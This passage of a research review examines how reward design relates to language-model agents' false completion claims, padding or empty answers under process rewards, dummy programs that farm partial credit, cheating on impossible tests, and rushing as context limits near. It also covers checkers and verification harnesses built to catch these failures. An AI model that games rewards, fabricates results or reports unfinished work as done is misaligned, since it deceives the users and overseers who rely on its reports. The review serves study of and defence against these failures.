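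But a model can exploit the minimum in a different way. A reply with one harmless step that scores 0.9 beats the honest solution in the example. Around training step 270, the model began to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on step scores. When they also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems, the average rose to 53.3. But when they trained another model on both rewards and doubled the weight of the step scores, it learned to write long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

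Training with process reward models has therefore led some language models to pad their output and others to stop immediately, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. Neither behavior is hovering in the strict sense, because process reward models score whether a step looks sound, and a sound step may still be far from the answer.

### Rewarding a better chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. A separate model, called the prover, is used to estimate that chance. If the prover would succeed 40% of the time before a step and 55% afterward, the step earns 0.15. A filler step after that leaves the chance at 55% and earns nothing, while a step that ruins the solution drops the chance to zero and loses 0.55. The choice of prover matters because one that always succeeds, or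 always fails, would give every step a reward of zero.

If the estimates were exact, the rewards for an attempt would add up to 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the chance of success at the start. Every failed attempt at the same problem would then have the same total. *Tev* avoids this by keeping the final potential, but a method that credits steps separately doesn't need to, because the individual rewards still show where each attempt went wrong. Real estimates contain errors that a model could learn to exploit, though filler steps would earn rewards only while they kept raising the estimate, which can't exceed 100%.

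*Rewarding Progress* reports that these rewards help models explore during training. Its best-known result is an accuracy gain of more than 8% over models that score only outcomes. That gain came from using the progress estimates to search for answers, so it provides little evidence about how models behave after training on them.

In some problems, a program can check each action exactly. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) used such checks to train a 4-billion-parameter model on three games and mathematics. On two benchmarks for agents, including the household simulator that Wang used, the model did better than those trained with the other methods compared. *Tev* cites this work for its reward of Φ itself, but a reward for correct actions gives the agent nothing for waiting unless waiting is the right move, while Φ keeps rewarding the agent for work it did earlier.

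### Partial credit for programs

Programming tasks usually come with tests, so the fraction of tests passed is an obvious measure of progress. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared rewarding models for that fraction with rewarding them only for passing every test. Rewarding the fraction didn't reliably improve the final results across several models and training algorithms.

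They explain that the fraction of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. For example, a program that handles only the easy cases might pass nine out of ten tests and still need a complete rewrite, while one with the right method and a single typo might pass none. Partly correct programs in the same group can also push the model in opposite directions, so their effects cancel.

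Rewarding a program just for running without errors can also do harm. In *Agnostics* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs in Lua, a programming language. A program earned 1 if it passed every test and 0.2 if it ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The model began to submit programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed value such as "0". It labeled them drafts and did not claim that they were finished. It then solved fewer problems than a comparison model trained without the partial reward.

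This strategy can be rational for a weak programmer. The dummy program earns a certain 0.2. An honest attempt passes with probability p, crashes with probability c and otherwise earns 0.2, so it is worth p + 0.2(1 − p − c). That is more than 0.2 only if

p > c/4.

A model whose honest attempts crash 40% of the time should therefore try only if it has more than a 10% chance of passing.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale, meant to teach a model to avoid crashes and produce output. Valid code earns 0.2, code that runs earns 0.4, and code that prints any output earns 0.6. The remaining 0.4 depends on the fraction of tests passed. If we ignore partial credit for tests and assume that crashing programs have valid syntax, an honest attempt beats a dummy program only if it is more likely to pass than to crash. The dummy program therefore has the higher expected reward in many more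 situations, although this calculation doesn't show that a model trained on this scale would find it.

### Subgoals on websites

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for reaching subgoals while they carried out requests on websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, judged whether the agent had reached each subgoal, and a second model judged the final result. This training raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate on a set of web tasks from 6.4% to 43.0%. The previous best open model had reached 38.4%.

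The 6.4% baseline was measured before training, so the gain includes any improvement the same training would have produced without subgoals. The researchers accept that their reward, unlike potential-based shaping, doesn't preserve the best policy. The reward also depends on a model's judgment, so an agent could earn it by only appearing to reach a subgoal. *Tev*'s exact comparison with the correct files leaves much less room for this.

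Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its attempts. The researchers found that agents often repeated unproductive actions or pursued the wrong intermediate goal. Repeated actions by a language-model agent are therefore weak evidence that a reward for nearness caused them.

### How much reward is left for the last step

The rewards for programs and computer tasks differ greatly in how much an agent gains by finishing. The table compares the reward for an agent that is 90% done, or has passed nine of ten tests, with the reward for one that has finished.

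| Reward | Almost finished | Finished | Share that depends on the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| *Tev* | 0.225 | 1.25 | 82% |
| *Agnostics* | 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
| Fraction of tests passed | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| *SecureCodeRL* | 0.96 | 1 | 4% |

Under the last two rewards, an agent with one failing test left has little reason to risk breaking its program. The studies can't show whether this matters in practice, because they used different models, tasks and training algorithms, and none varied only how steeply the reward rises near completion. *Tev* used a weight of 0.25 in every run, and Wang changed the size of the whole reward without changing its shape. GPT-5 made the reward steeper for the robot arm that stalled at the socket, but changed other parts of the reward at the same time.

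Researchers could use *Tev*'s tasks to test directly whether a small reward for the last step causes agents to stall. They could train three copies of a model on changes in Φ, Φ² and Φ⁴, with everything else the same. All three scores run from 0 to 1, but going from Φ = 0.9 to Φ = 1 earns 0.1 under Φ, 0.19 under Φ² and 0.34 under Φ⁴. If the small reward causes stalling, the copy trained on Φ should spend the most turns with almost finished work that it doesn't submit.

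## Observations of completion claims by language-model agents

If being close to the goal makes agents more likely to declare a task finished, their false completion claims should cluster when little work remains. Testing this requires a record of what an agent claimed, what it had done and how much work remained when it made the claim. Few studies of language-model agents record all three.

### False success reports in simulated houses

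The closest study is *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark, VIGIL, puts a model in control of a robot in a simulated house. The model sees one first-person image per step and isn't told whether its last action worked. It can move, look around, act on an object by choosing a point in the image, or submit a report, which ends the episode. The tasks in the 1,000 episodes range from clicking on a visible object within 5 steps to moving an obstacle out of the way before handling another object within 40.

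VIGIL scores each model on how often the house ended up in the required state and on how often the model also reported this correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same first score (40.4% and 39.9%), but their second scores were 37.1% and 17.4%.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models and examined ten in detail. For these ten, they measured progress at the moment of each false success report, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on factors such as the distance to the target and the state of the objects. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of the false reports came at exactly zero progress, meaning the robot had neither moved closer nor changed anything relevant. Most of the others came at intermediate progress, and almost none above 0.75. The table shows four of the models.

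| Model | Episodes in which it reached the goal | Of these, ended without a report | False success reports | Share at zero progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 4 | 225 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 4 | 302 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 15 | 650 | 88% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 201 | 49 | 84% |

These results contradict the simple account that agents claim success because they have almost achieved it. They don't rule out an effect of nearness, because they count claims without counting opportunities to make them. In an invented example, a model makes 100 decisions at zero progress and falsely claims success in 10. It makes only 5 decisions above 0.75 progress and falsely claims success in 1. Ten of its 11 false claims occur at zero progress, but its rate of false claims is twice as high near the goal (20% against 10%).

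Zero progress can also occur close to the goal. In the clicking tasks, the robot starts one correct click from success, and a wrong click probably earns no partial progress. These tasks can't account for most of Claude Sonnet 4's false reports at zero progress, because it made about 570 of them but failed only 77 clicking tasks.

### Misperception or a habit of reporting success

A model might falsely report success because it misjudges what it sees, or because it habitually ends with a success report whatever it sees. Both would produce the same report when the model had made no progress, and VIGIL records only actions and reports, so Chen and colleagues can't tell the two apart.

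There is some evidence for each. In one group of tasks, the robot only had to report whether a visible object was open or closed, or on or off. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 46% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 in 72%, so the models can misjudge even simple scenes. Claude Sonnet 4 also submitted a report in 92% of the episodes in which it had not reached the goal, which is consistent with treating the report as its normal way to finish.

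Chen and colleagues also ran the episodes with two extra signals, one for when an object was out of reach and one for when the model's path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, so many of them may have occurred because the model had no signal that an action had failed. But it ran out of steps more often, and its rate of correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points. A more direct test would give the model the true state of the house just before it reports. Misperception of the house could not then explain a false report of success.

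### Reaching the goal and carrying on

InternVL3.5-38B, by contrast, reached the goal in 399 episodes but ran out of steps without reporting completion in 201 of them. It more likely failed to recognize that it had finished than hovered near the goal, because most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation commands. The final scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

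The failure lowered InternVL3.5-38B's score. Chen and colleagues calculated that the model would have scored 29.1% instead of 17.4% if every episode had ended with an automatic success report. Most of the other models would have scored worse with automatic reports. When models correctly reported success, they did so quickly, on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after reaching the goal.

### Customers who can check the result

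Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by models from eight families. The benchmark, τ²-bench, checks whether the company's final records match what the customer's request required. A false success is a failed conversation in which the agent says in its last message that it has done the job, for example by confirming a refund that was never issued.

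To find these cases, Advani searched the last message of each failed conversation for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and admissions of failure, such as "I cannot". Advani labeled messages with both or neither as ambiguous. A person who checked 200 conversations agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. Most conversations succeeded, so false successes occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail conversations and 0.4% of telecom ones. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer has a phone and can check whether the problem is fixed. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to rely on what the agent says.

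The difference suggests that an independent check can prevent false claims, but the evidence comes from only one telecom domain, whose tasks also differ in other ways. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes telecom tasks run without a customer, which the agent ends itself by sending a "done" signal. GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63 of 114 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 30, though a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent made a false claim. In one case, an agent declared the task done when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200. These are different models from Advani's, but the case shows that telecom tasks don't prevent false claims by themselves.

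Advani's second dataset, AppWorld, involves tasks in personal apps for email, music, payments and shopping. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. Of 1,879 failed attempts with a recorded status, agents marked 75.8% as successes. This figure excludes agent designs that never record a failure. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder) are several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current agents make false claims.

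The share of failures that agents marked as successes fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest. Agents therefore seem less likely to notice or admit a failure when the task looks simple. They could still make more false claims on hard tasks if they fail those more often. For example, an agent that failed 10% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones would make false claims in about 9% of its easy attempts and 35% of its hard ones.

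AppWorld doesn't measure progress, but the agents' actions give a rough idea of it. The sequences most typical of false successes consisted largely of looking up information, such as payment cards or past transactions, before recording a success. Honest failures more often included repeated attempts to change something, such as placing the same order several times. Many of the agents that falsely claimed success therefore seem to have changed little or nothing, which resembles the zero-progress reports in VIGIL.

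### Claiming to have read everything

File reviews test more directly whether nearness matters, because researchers can count how much an agent has read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review between 100 and 519 documents or code files, write a one-page summary and explain how they had scoped the review. All the files fit within the context window of each proprietary model tested, so those models didn't have to skip any for lack of room.

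The researchers ran 12 models up to 100 times each, for 1,140 runs in total. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the agent's tool output. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files.

| What the agent disclosed about an incomplete review | Share of incomplete reviews |
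|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These groups made up 80.4% of incomplete reviews overall, ranging from 59% to 96% by model. The researchers had also planted errors in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these errors, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

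Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This is stronger evidence against a nearness effect than the VIGIL result, because it compares rates of false claims at different levels of progress. But the comparison is observational, and how much agents read varied with the model and the task.

In a further experiment, the researchers told some agents to work alone and others to delegate parts of the review to subagents, separate copies that report back to the main agent. Delegation raised the average share of files read from 87% to 97%. Among incomplete reviews, the share that explicitly claimed to be complete fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but the share that were misleading in either way rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Agents closer to a complete review were therefore less likely to disclose a gap. Nearness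 to the goal could explain this, but the main agent may also not have known which files its subagents had skipped. Misleading reviews still fell from 46% to about 31% of all reviews, because fewer reviews were incomplete.

The rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers designed to require thorough reading, so they don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model's results worse.

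### Reports along the way

Final reports show only what an agent claims when it stops. Wang and colleagues collected reports throughout the task by telling agents on τ²-bench to end every message to a customer with one of four labels, meaning that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had finished. To find the correct label for each message, they replayed the conversation up to that message and checked the state of the system.

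Of the 11 models that completed the full set of telecom tasks, four usually left out the label. Several others were accurate at the beginning and end but not in between. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct more than 90% of the time before acting and almost 90% of the time after finishing, but no more than 12% of the time in the middle.

Most of these errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle stage, 82–90% of wrong labels were for a stage the agent had already passed, and 10–18% were early claims of completion. Claude Sonnet 5's share of correct labels fell from 31% in the first fifth of the middle stage to 5% in the last. If getting closer to the end mainly made agents overconfident, most of the errors should be early claims of completion.

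Some newer models reported their progress accurately mid-task but often did not report that they had finished. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was correct in all 726 of its mid-task reports, but in only 48% of its reports after the task was complete. These figures ignore a formatting fault that made all its labels invalid. In every error after completion, it reported an earlier stage. It may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was fixed, which would be sensible.

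In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave nine models scripted conversations in which one step remained. They kept the remaining work the same and changed who was responsible for it. When the model had the tool for that step and was responsible for it, it falsely reported completion in 6.2% of cases. When the researchers took the tool away and assigned the step to another system, the rate rose to 64.4%.

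The task was equally close to completion in both versions, so something other than nearness must have caused the increase. The models may have used the label to mean that their own part was finished, even though the instructions defined it to mean that the whole task was finished. The experiment changed the tool and the responsibility together, so this comparison can't show which mattered more.

### False claims about nearly finished work

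In other cases, the work was, or seemed to be, almost done. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that the model Kimi K3 had failed. The agent usually kept track of its intermediate work and went wrong at the end, when it had to verify the result. In three cases it found a discrepancy in its own checks, attributed it to something outside its work, such as a fault in its test program, and stopped. It reported that it had verified every requirement, but the official grader failed the work on the point the agent had dismissed.

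These failures are closer to the goal than most of those in VIGIL, possibly in part because Kimi K3 could do much of the work, whereas many of the VIGIL models struggled to control the robot at all. An agent that usually gets further will make more of its false claims near the goal, even if nearness has no effect on whether it makes them. Kimi K3 also didn't know exactly what the grader would check, so some of its claims may have been honest mistakes.

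An agent can also treat a task as nearly finished when no work has been done. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed a failed attempt and inherited a list that wrongly showed almost every step as complete. The agent trusted the list instead of checking the files, ticked off the remaining steps, and declared the task complete without changing any files.

False claims also occur in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check that a feature was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts of the task were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it gave an error because a database column was missing. Smyth and colleagues classified about 23% of the problems they identified in these sessions as inaccurate self-reporting. This is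 a share of the problems, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports were wrong.

### What developers have reported about causes

The training rewards of most of these models are not public, so none of these observations can show that rewards that grow near a goal caused the false claims. False claims by agents that have made no progress are hard to explain by such rewards alone, because a reward for closeness gives these agents nothing for saying they have finished. A grader that accepts a convincing report would reward a false claim however far the agent was from the goal.

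OpenAI has given an explanation of this second kind. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company traced its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. The change didn't solve the problem, and we can't tell whether it helped without a version trained the old way. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviors seen in coding work.

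Anthropic now tests its models for false completion claims before release. It has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

Smyth and colleagues suggest another possible cause that doesn't require a faulty grader. If the tasks used in training are easy enough that a model always does the work it reports, training never distinguishes doing the work from saying that it is done. The difference would appear only later, when the work became long or tedious. They didn't test either explanation.

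### What external checks changed

Many agent systems let the model decide when to stop instead of having something else check the work first. Wang and colleagues examined 17 widely used frameworks for building agents and found that 13 normally end a task on a signal from the model.

A second model that reads the conversation does not reliably detect false claims of success. Advani tested five judge models on telling false successes from real ones, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when given the full requirements of the task, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple program trained on word patterns scored about 0.83. When each method flagged the 10% of conversations it ranked as most suspicious, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, so Advani recommends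 using it only to choose conversations for human review.

Other systems inspect the work itself. In *StateAct* (2026), a separate checker starts when an agent operating a computer tries to finish. It has access only to the original instructions and the machine, so the agent's account can't influence the result. It must find the file or record that the task names, and it can send the agent back up to three times. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a similar check on a spreadsheet with 21 missing cities. The agent reported that it was done after filling in eight, and the checker kept the task open until all 21 were filled in. A simpler agent without the checker also left many cells blank, but it ran out of steps without claiming to be done.

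Preventing an agent from falsely claiming to be finished doesn't make it able to finish. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, tested this with tasks that required a set number of items, such as finding 50 suitable files in a code repository. A program counted the valid items, so a claim of completion was false if the count was below the target. In one version, the system did not let the agent stop early. In another, it also tracked what the agent had already submitted and steered it toward new items.

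With GPT models, tracking raised success on the file-finding tasks to 69–78%. When the system only blocked agents from stopping, they still submitted duplicates and did badly on large targets. On a second set of tasks, which required small edits and checks, agents completed between 25% and 50% with tracking. Without it they completed none, even when the system blocked them from stopping. These agents claimed completion early partly because they had lost track of the work. Cai and colleagues also found that commercial coding agents solved many tasks with a target of 50 items but only three out of nine with a target of 100.

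Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of checking work, using seven models on two sets of programming tasks. The table shows the average gain in the percentage of tasks solved for three kinds of check, and the cost of each relative to no added check.

| Check | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
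| Tell the agent at the start to verify its work | 3.3 points | 3.9 points | 0.94–1.08 |
| Reject the agent's first attempt to finish | 2.1–6.0 points | 4.1–6.2 points | 1.48–1.76 |
| Have a separate model inspect and test the work | 5.9–9.5 points | 3.9–6.6 points | 1.00–1.25 |

Unlike Advani's judges, the separate model could run its own tests, which may be why it was more useful. Zhang and colleagues measured how many tasks the agents solved but did not count false claims. An agent could solve more tasks and still misreport its remaining failures, so the gains don't show that any of these checks made agents' reports more honest.

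Their results also don't settle whether a checker should see the agent's account of its work, which *StateAct* forbids. On Terminal-Bench, reviewers that saw the full record of the agent's actions produced larger gains (8.4 and 9.5 points) than reviewers that saw only its changes (5.9 and 6.9). On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gain came from a reviewer that saw only the changes.

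## Observations of shortcuts and rushing near a limit

An agent on a long task often nears the end of the work and the end of its budget at about the same time. Suppose it has to review 100 files. If its budget covers only 60, then after 55 files it is close to the limit with almost half the work left. If its budget covers 300, then after 95 files it is close to the goal and far from the limit. If its budget covers exactly 100, it approaches both together, and an observer who sees it start to skim can't tell whether the goal or the limit is the cause.

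### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of its context window

In 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarize its work and make quicker decisions as its context window filled up (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). The model sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of space, even if it had plenty. Its estimates of the tokens it had left were precise but consistently too low.

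Cognition stopped the shortcuts by switching on a mode with a million-token window and capping use at 200,000 tokens, the model's usual limit. This changed only how much room the model appeared to have, not how much it could use, so neither closeness to the goal nor the amount of text easily explains the difference. Nolan gives no figures, so it isn't clear how often the model took shortcuts before or after the change.

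Anthropic, which makes the model, ran into the same problem when it built a system for long programming jobs. Replacing the earlier part of the conversation with a summary (*compaction*) wasn't enough, so the engineers had to clear the context window entirely and pass notes to a fresh agent. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the rushing was gone when they ran the same system with the later Claude Opus 4.5, so working near a limit doesn't make every model rush.

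### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

Developers call this behavior *context anxiety*. In *Lost in Context*, an MIT study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Two disks take 3 moves, and twelve take 4,095.

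The researchers gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes and asked them to write out every move. They had a language model search the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write. To check the labels, three people labeled 50 of the attempts. The people agreed with one another at 0.48, and the automatic labels agreed with the people's consensus at 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The labels are noisy, partly because people also find such statements hard to identify.

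Giving up over length accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 11% of those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had observed. The two studies may have measured different behaviors. Cognition observed a model whose context window filled up as it worked, while the models in the puzzle gave up over the length of an answer they had yet to write. They were far from the goal, and their output showed more concern about length as the number of disks increased.

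After each attempt, Igbinedion and colleagues asked the model how many tokens its answer had used. Models that had expressed concern about length overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. The researchers argue that models give up because they overestimate what a solution requires. That is plausible, but the estimates came after the answers, so they can't show that the misjudgment came before the models gave up.

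Adjusted for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in attempts where the model expressed worry. Some of this gap comes from attempts where the model gave up without writing out the moves. Correct answers were also 54% longer when the model expressed worry. On a second task, finding a path through a grid, attempts with expressed worry were again less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter, so the extra length may be specific to the puzzle.

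The worry was probably justified for twelve disks. The researchers estimate that a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, or roughly 102,000 tokens for twelve disks, and the Claude models could write at most 64,000. The estimate may be too high, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the twelve-disk problems. Ten disks would take about 26,000 tokens, so the limit doesn't justify giving up on those problems.

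Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to train the behavior away by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on reasoning that led to correct solutions and expressed no worry about length. They report that this cut context anxiety by more than half. In a version trained only on even numbers of disks, the rate fell from 28% to 12% at five disks and from 63% to 34% at seven. Accuracy at seven disks rose only from 3% to 7%, or from one problem in 30 to two, which suggests that most attempts at that size would have failed even if the model had kept going.

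### When newer models compress their own history

All six models in the puzzle study date from 2025. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (November 2026), Devoto, Vem and colleagues tested four newer models at the chipmaker NVIDIA. Each model could replace parts of its history with summaries whenever it chose, and a display showed how much of its context it had used. The tasks were 22 machine-learning competitions and 90 questions about US government finances that required searching through documents.

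Some runs included an instruction to consider compressing the context only once it was 85% full. The table shows the median percentage of the context in use when three of the models first compressed it.

| Model | Context budget (tokens) | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compressed | 16% |

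The timing of the fourth model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed less. A model that compresses at 16% or 29% isn't reacting to a nearby limit, though Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too. It also had an accurate display of the space left, so it was less likely to make Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistake of misjudging that space. Compression can be sensible, because models find information less reliably in a long history, and it lets the work continue. But it seemed to hurt the performance of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more and no timing instruction, they scored about 8 points lower than when the software compressed their history automatically. The other two models showed no comparable loss.

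Claude Opus 5.5's behavior when its context was nearly full looks more like rushing. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, the software warned each model as it approached the limit. Opus 5.5 usually responded by giving its answer, while the other models mostly compressed their history and carried on. At small budgets, Opus 5.5 also scored lower than it did with automatic compression, and the gap closed as the budget grew. It may have been answering before it had found enough evidence. The questions were the same at every budget, so the limit explains this pattern better than closeness to the goal does.

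### Why a limit might make a model rush

Training can teach a model to avoid long attempts. Devoto and colleagues point out that Kimi K3's developers gave a reward of −1 to attempts that exceeded a token budget. In an invented example, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a model has an answer that is 50% likely to be right. Further checking would raise this to 70% but brings a 20% risk of exceeding the budget. Stopping now is worth 0.5, while checking is worth

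0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.36,

so the model should stop. If exceeding the budget earned 0 instead of −1, checking would be worth 0.56 and the model should continue. A penalty for length can therefore make rushing the best policy without any reward for nearness. Whether it caused Kimi K3's early compression is a conjecture, since nobody has compared the model with a version trained without the penalty.

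Models also become less accurate as their context gets longer, and the resulting mistakes could look like carelessness near a limit. Anthropic treats this loss of accuracy as a separate problem from wrapping up early. The loss of accuracy doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved normally when it had the same usable space but a larger apparent context window.

Task difficulty is harder to rule out, because hard tasks take longer and bring agents closer to their limits. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), runs got longer as tasks got harder for all 19 coding agents. Comparing behavior late in long runs with behavior in short runs therefore partly means comparing hard tasks with easy ones. Difficulty probably contributed to the worry about large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but Cognition's tasks didn't become easier when the window appeared to grow.

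A reward for nearness fits these observations worst. In the corridor example, such a reward gave the agent a reason to use up its time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped early. Partial credit for the final state could encourage an agent to submit what it had before reaching the limit, but the approaching limit would still be what prompted it to stop.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Coding agents also take shortcuts when they are far from a limit. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told agents to follow the instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set based on real software projects, but only 2.9% in a similar set of small programming problems.

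These rates depended on the agents' options and instructions. When agents could stop and flag the task for a person, GPT-5's rate on another set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. On one set of small problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. An agent may cheat solely because it has no acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, however close it is to finishing.

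Newer studies also find large differences between models. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine agents and found that some rarely cheated on one type of task but often cheated on another. Reminders reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), three models cheated in 264 attempts at impossible coding tasks and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of them. Some reported that all the tests passed, which was true but misleading.

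In one version of *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues changed one expected result per task, so a correct program would fail only one test. An agent with such a program resembles the students who were one word short of their goal. But every task in that version was changed this way, so there is nothing to compare them with. Researchers could change one, three or ten results in the same task and see whether agents cheat more when a correct program would fail fewer tests. As in the word game, though, the agent closest to passing would also need the smallest cheat.

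Repeated failure may also lead agents to cheat. Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on one set of tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after legitimate attempts fail, although more submissions also give them more chances to cheat. Anthropic, which has studied patterns inside a model that represent emotions, suggests that training models not to associate failing tests with desperation could make such shortcuts less likely.

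### When in a run the shortcut occurs

*Truthgate* (2026) found little sign that repeated failure leads to cheating. It compared 55 runs in which agents cheated on impossible coding tasks with 305 in which they didn't. The median cheat came on the fourth turn, and in 16 of the 55 runs the agent cheated in its first version of the program, before running any tests. The number of consecutive failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance. The agents could read the tests, and many seem to have cheated as soon as they saw the contradiction that made the task impossible.

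In two other studies, shortcuts came much later. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, looked for the first sign of a shortcut in 57 runs and could identify it in 51. The median first sign came 71% of the way through the run, and 30 of the 51 fell in the final third, where 17 would be expected if shortcuts were equally likely at any point. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 314 runs with shortcuts and found that the median first attempt came 60% of the way through and the median first success came at 76%.

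Measuring a shortcut's position as a share of the run can make it look later than it was, because a successful shortcut tends to end the run early. Suppose a task takes 40 steps to do honestly, and an agent takes a shortcut at step 14 and submits at step 20. The shortcut came 70% of the way through the run, but an honest agent would have been only about a third of the way through the work at step 14. *Truthgate* counted turns from the start, so its results may not conflict with the other two.

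An agent may also need time to discover that a shortcut exists. In 27 of the 51 runs, Huang and colleagues linked the start of the behavior to something the agent had observed, such as a lenient scoring rule. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten word games in a row. They often played several before first exploiting a flaw, then almost always exploited it again. Shortcuts would therefore become more common later in the run, even though each game started from scratch.

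Some evidence counts against nearness to a goal as the cause of made-up results. *Failure as a Process* (2026) identified the step after which each failed coding run could no longer be saved, and found that 84% of fabrication began at or after that step. Agents may therefore invent results once real success is no longer possible. However, the median fabrication began on that same step, so in many runs the fabrication itself may have made the run unrecoverable.

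None of these studies measured how much legitimate work remained when the shortcut began, so their timing results can't show whether nearness to the goal had an effect. A study testing this would need to record the remaining budget and a progress score like the one in *Tev* at every step.

### The last round of a game

Researchers can use a repeated game of known length to study the effect of an approaching end when no goal is getting closer. Affonso (2026) had 25 models play several games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told them the number of rounds in advance (*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*). The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the ten-round cooperation games.

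| Model | First round | Tenth and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% | 56–57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% |

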